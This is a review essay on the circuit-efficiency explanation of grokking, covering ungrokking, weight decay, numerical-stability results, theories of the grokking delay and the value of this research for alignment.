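The paper develops the remaining explanation on Shah's list, the simplicity of the generalising solution. Shah described the paper as "basically an elaboration, formalization, and confirmation" of the theory in Nanda and colleagues' appendix. Much of the support from ungrokking therefore applies to this whole family of explanations, including the earlier model by Davies and colleagues. The version by Varma and colleagues deserves additional credit because they named a quantity they could measure and derived the prediction about weight decay from it.

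Shah had offered an early version in a summary of Power and colleagues' paper. He suggested that a memorising network reaches a probability of perhaps 0.95 for the right answers, then moves more or less randomly until it finds the simpler general solution, which gradient descent can easily push to 0.99. Quintin Pope responded on LessWrong with a different mechanism, in which general circuits come to dominate because more training examples reinforce them, and many narrow circuits gradually merge into broader ones.

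Shah compared the two accounts after the 2023 experiments. He thought he had been right that memorising produces less confident answers, and that Pope had been right that the general circuit develops smoothly. He still believed, with less certainty, that there are no intermediate circuits between pure memorising and pure generalising. He said the paper should probably have cited Pope's post, but that Pope's account was wrong and would be hard to reconcile with semi-grokking.

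That last criticism is debatable. A circuit that handles only part of the addition table would produce middling accuracy, and the runs that paused at several levels could reflect a series of increasingly broad circuits. Ungrokking is a clearer problem for Pope's account. Under that account, a general circuit that answers all 400 remaining examples should still receive more reinforcement than 400 narrow circuits that answer one each, so the network should have continued to generalise.

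## Later tests of the theory and the value of the method for alignment

According to the theory, networks favour the more efficient circuit because of weight decay. Yet Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues therefore accept that their explanation is incomplete.

They defend the theory by suggesting that some other effect also favours the generalising circuit, such as implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent itself to settle on some solutions rather than others. The speed of the transition would then depend on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Grokking would take longer with weaker weight decay, but would still happen without any.

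### A second effect or a patch

The reply fits facts that were already known and doesn't identify the second effect, but it is testable in principle. If the two effects add up, the delay should lengthen as weight decay weakens and then level off. Networks should also ungrok without weight decay. If the second effect ranks circuits by something other than parameter norm, D_crit should change once weight decay is weak enough for that effect to matter.

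The candidate that Varma and colleagues name looks too slow. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) cites an estimate that plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss would need about 10^100 steps to grok without weight decay. Networks trained with Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, have grokked with this loss and no weight decay, but slingshots, which are spikes in the loss, accompanied the grokking. The paper attributes these spikes to low numerical precision. In such cases the second effect may be partly a result of that low precision.

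Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found another numerical problem. On a computer, the cross-entropy can reach zero, which it never does in exact arithmetic. Once the right answer's logit is far enough above the others (by roughly 20 in 32-bit arithmetic), the exponentials of the other logits are too small to change the sum of all the exponentials. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, and learning stalls. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual conversion of logits into probabilities with one that avoids this error, and their networks grokked without regularisation.

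This supports the reply, since something other than weight decay evidently can lead a network to generalise. But it also suggests that weight decay has a second role in ordinary grokking, which is to keep logits small enough for training to continue, without selecting between circuits. This can't be the full explanation, though, because a network that had merely stalled would not ungrok.

### Generalising with a rising or fixed norm

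Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, used the same numerical fix. They trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the questions in addition modulo 113 until it grokked. They then used it as the teacher for a new network, which had only 20% of the questions in addition modulo 107. The new network learned from both the right answers and the teacher's probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. It generalised quickly, even without weight decay, while its parameter norm kept rising. Without a teacher, networks given the same 20% had not generalised after 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

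Singh and colleagues describe this as grokking below the critical data size, which they put at about 25% of the questions. By this they mean the smallest dataset on which a network generalises within a limited training run, and *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) uses the term in much the same way. D_crit, by contrast, is the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and it is only about 4 to 8% of the questions. Between the two thresholds, generalising is already more efficient than memorising, but the network may take far more than 30,000 steps to generalise. This happened in many of the semi-grokking runs, which used 12 to 16% of the questions.

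The experiment therefore provides little evidence about D_crit, but it is relevant to the role of norms. Singh and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights, and they are right about distilled networks. This is less damaging to the theory of circuit efficiency than it sounds. Without weight decay, even an efficient circuit can keep growing, because larger logits still lower the cross-entropy. Distillation also probably makes memorising less efficient, because a memorising circuit has to store the teacher's probabilities as well as the answers.

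Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks on modular addition and rescaled the weights after every step to hold the weight norm at a chosen level. The networks grokked at every level tested, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took to grok.

Circuit efficiency is consistent with the first finding, because a network with a fixed norm can still lower its cross-entropy by moving norm to the more efficient circuit. But the theory doesn't explain why the delay grows exponentially. The relationship also changed in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network so that the size of the weights matters less.

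*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports rapid generalisation in networks whose weights were periodically rescaled to a fixed norm. It argues that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. On this view, weight decay speeds up grokking by shrinking the weights, so that the same update changes the network more. This is a serious alternative explanation for the speed of grokking, but it is less obvious how it would explain ungrokking.

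### A collapse on the original dataset

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports the finding that fits worst with the reply about a second effect. Prakash and Martin repeated two standard grokking experiments, one with a small network that classifies handwritten digits and one with a transformer that learns modular addition, and trained for about ten million steps without weight decay. Both networks grokked but much later lost their ability to generalise, although training accuracy stayed perfect and the training set had not changed. In the digit network, test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%.

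Prakash and Martin distinguish this "anti-grokking" from ungrokking and note that it lies outside the theory, which assumes weight decay. The collapse therefore doesn't count against the original theory. But if a second regularising effect favours the generalising circuit without weight decay, it should have prevented the collapse. Either the effect is weak or temporary, or something else eventually outweighs it. Adding weight decay to the digit network reduced the collapse, which agrees with the theory's claim that weight decay supports generalising circuits.

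The collapse also calls into question part of Shah's argument against the random-walk explanation. That part relied on grokked networks continuing to generalise on an unchanged dataset, but without weight decay they apparently can stop. Numerical error could also explain the collapse, after so many steps with nothing to restrain the weights. Repeating the runs at higher precision would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

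Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the original ungrokking experiment. For semi-grokking, the closest to a replication is Huang and colleagues' work on narrower networks.

### Theories of the delay

Several recent theories address a question that circuit efficiency left open, namely how long grokking takes. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delay is proportional to

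(1/(ηα))·log(N_mem/N_gen)

where η is the learning rate, α the strength of weight decay, and N_mem and N_gen the squared parameter norms after memorising and after generalising. In the paper's experiments the ratio of the squared norms ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the formula then gives about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, up to a constant factor. The 293 runs fitted the predicted dependence on weight decay and learning rate closely. A method based on the law, applied at the moment of memorisation, predicted the remaining delay with an average error of about 35%.

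The law supports circuit efficiency's second ingredient, because it requires the generalising solution to have the smaller norm. The third ingredient, that the generalising circuit forms slowly, is less important under the law. Varma and colleagues use it to explain the delay, but under the law the delay is mainly the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights. Nanda and colleagues saw both processes in their network, so neither explanation seems complete.

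Other results show that a delay doesn't require competing circuits. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. When a linear model has more weights than training examples, the examples determine only some combinations of the weights. The other combinations keep their random starting values, which spoil predictions on new inputs until weight decay removes them. Xu and colleagues showed that sufficiently weak weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a similar timescale for linear models and found that delays in modular addition follow it.

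So the fact that weaker weight decay lengthens grokking is poor evidence for two circuits. Ungrokking remains better evidence because it has a steep threshold in dataset size. A linear model would also forget if it lost training examples, since weight decay would erase any combinations of weights that the remaining examples no longer determined. In the simplest case, however, the model's error would grow in proportion to the number of these combinations, with no sudden jump at a particular dataset size.

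In a third model, weight decay hinders grokking, the reverse of its usual role. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026), one faint feature of the input determines the answer, while hundreds of random features can help fit the training examples but not new ones. The model fits the random features quickly and learns the faint one slowly, so it groks without weight decay. Using the faint feature takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. With 400 examples, 360 random features and a very faint signal, a weight decay of only 0.001 prevented grokking.

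The generalising solution here is inefficient in the theory's sense, but the model learns it anyway because the random features can't fit the training data perfectly by themselves. This mechanism differs from a choice between two circuits that both fit the data, and the difference suggests that "grokking" covers delays with more than one cause.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) comes closest to incorporating the theory into a broader one. The circuit efficiency theory assumes that there are memorising and generalising circuits, whereas this paper derives both kinds of solution from the shape of the optimisation problem, which changes with the amount of data. Near a critical amount, both kinds can exist, which the paper identifies with semi-grokking.

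The same paper reports a result that efficiency alone would not predict. When trained on 20% of the questions in addition modulo 127, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 generalised, while one with a rate of 0.005 memorised. The learning rate doesn't change either circuit's efficiency, so the course of training helped to determine which solution the network reached, as it did with the two values of D_crit that Varma and colleagues found.

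### Two predictions without a test

In the AXRP interview, Filan proposed finding a case of grokking that doesn't depend on weight decay, then continuing training on smaller and smaller subsets of the data. There should again be a critical size below which the network ungroks. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, provided that training selects the most efficient circuit under some other measure of efficiency. He suggested several measures, including how much of the network's capacity a circuit uses and how well it withstands interference from other circuits.

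Suitable cases for the experiment now exist, but no one appears to have run it. Truong and colleagues describe work from *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) in which networks grok because training favours sparse or low-rank weights, often while the parameter norm grows. The networks of Prieto and colleagues could also be used. Prakash and Martin came close to running the experiment, but they never reduced the training set, so we can't tell from the collapse they observed whether there is a critical training-set size.

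Varma's second suggestion was to calculate the small gap between training and test performance at any dataset size from the measured efficiencies of the two circuits. This would be a much riskier prediction than the original four because it would be numerical. It appears to be untested and would be hard to carry out. Suppose the memorising circuit needs twice as much norm as the generalising one. The formula for the best mixture then gives the generalising circuit 4 times the weight of the memorising one if κ = 1, but 256 times the weight if κ = 1.6. The calculation therefore needs an accurate relation between norm and logits, the part of the theory that the team's own measurements seemed to contradict.

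Song and Ye made a quantitative prediction that worked better. They used division modulo primes up to 139 to fit formulas for how long networks take to memorise and to generalise. Extrapolating from these formulas, they predicted that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they sampled grokked in all ten runs. The exact boundary remains uncertain, but the prediction could easily have failed. Its success supports the idea that grokking is a race between two processes, but isn't direct evidence about efficiency.

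### What the work offers alignment research

Filan asked Varma why people worried about AI taking over should study an effect seen mainly in toy settings. Varma gave two reasons that an alignment researcher might have had in 2021. One was that grokking superficially resembles a feared scenario in which a network behaves normally and then suddenly starts to generalise very differently. The other, which interested him more, was that grokking was a confusing fact about deep learning and might reveal something general.

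Varma wanted to know what kinds of programs a training process tends to find, because that would help predict how a system will behave in new situations. Interpretability research often examines the inner workings of one trained network. In the science of deep learning that Varma described, researchers would instead study what a given training method and dataset tend to produce. They would propose a theory, derive predictions and test them, as his team had done. He considered such work important, tractable and neglected, and said that many of these opinions came from talking to Shah.

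Varma called this work high-risk and high-reward. He thought companies had trouble justifying long periods without visible improvements to their models, while safety researchers had reason to pursue several independent approaches. He was less sure about the danger that the same knowledge would make AI systems more capable. He guessed that it would not speed up progress much, but he had some sympathy for the view that researchers should do this work in secret.

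When the paper came out, Shah wrote that the project had taken longer than expected and had been less useful for alignment than the team had hoped, and that they were moving on to other work. He was not very surprised by its limited usefulness, because the team had expected from the start that this kind of research would either succeed only occasionally or need much more progress before it could help with practical proposals.

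Shah estimated that a follow-up experiment measuring how D_crit changes with the number of layers would take the team about a week, but that reaching a general conclusion could take months or years. Other training settings might need to change along with the number of layers, and those changes could reverse the result.

His verdict doesn't refute Varma's case, since a high-risk programme will include disappointing projects. But the possible reward can't justify such a programme indefinitely. Eventually one of its theories has to yield useful knowledge about a system that alignment researchers care about, and circuit efficiency has not yet done so.

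Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) apply a similar standard to the whole field in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They argue that grokking rarely matters in practical applications, so explaining it is worth little more than solving a puzzle unless the explanation improves a broader theory of deep learning. They contrast such theories with ad hoc hypotheses made to fit a single phenomenon.

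To illustrate the second kind, Jeffares and van der Schaar made up a theory based on prime numbers. They rounded a network's parameters, counted the primes among them and found that the count tracked test performance in an example of grokking. The count also tracked it in double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. One could invent an explanation for why training favors prime-valued weights, and even try to improve networks by controlling the number of primes. They expect such efforts to be fruitless, because a good fit to the data that inspired a theory is little evidence of its value.

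Circuit efficiency is clearly better than the prime-number theory because it proposes a mechanism and made successful predictions. But Varma and colleagues tested it only on the kind of small algorithmic tasks in which researchers already study grokking, so by Jeffares and van der Schaar's standard its demonstrated reach is limited. Jeffares and van der Schaar's examples of broader benefits from grokking research include the numerical fix by Prieto and colleagues, but not circuit efficiency.

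If the theory's claim about weight decay holds for large networks, it would help explain why they generalise when they could memorise their training data instead. Varma and colleagues expect the general ideas to carry over but acknowledge that efficiency is harder to define in large networks. A language model has many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and none of them fits all the training data by itself.

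Varma and colleagues offer one possible extension. In concurrent experiments that they cite, transformers learned to use examples in their input, then came to rely on information stored in their weights instead. With weight decay, the ability to use examples lasted, and Varma and colleagues suggest that this was because it was the more general and efficient solution. If so, the theory implies that this ability should fade even with weight decay if the training set is small enough. Testing this would apply the theory beyond grokking, as Jeffares and van der Schaar ask.
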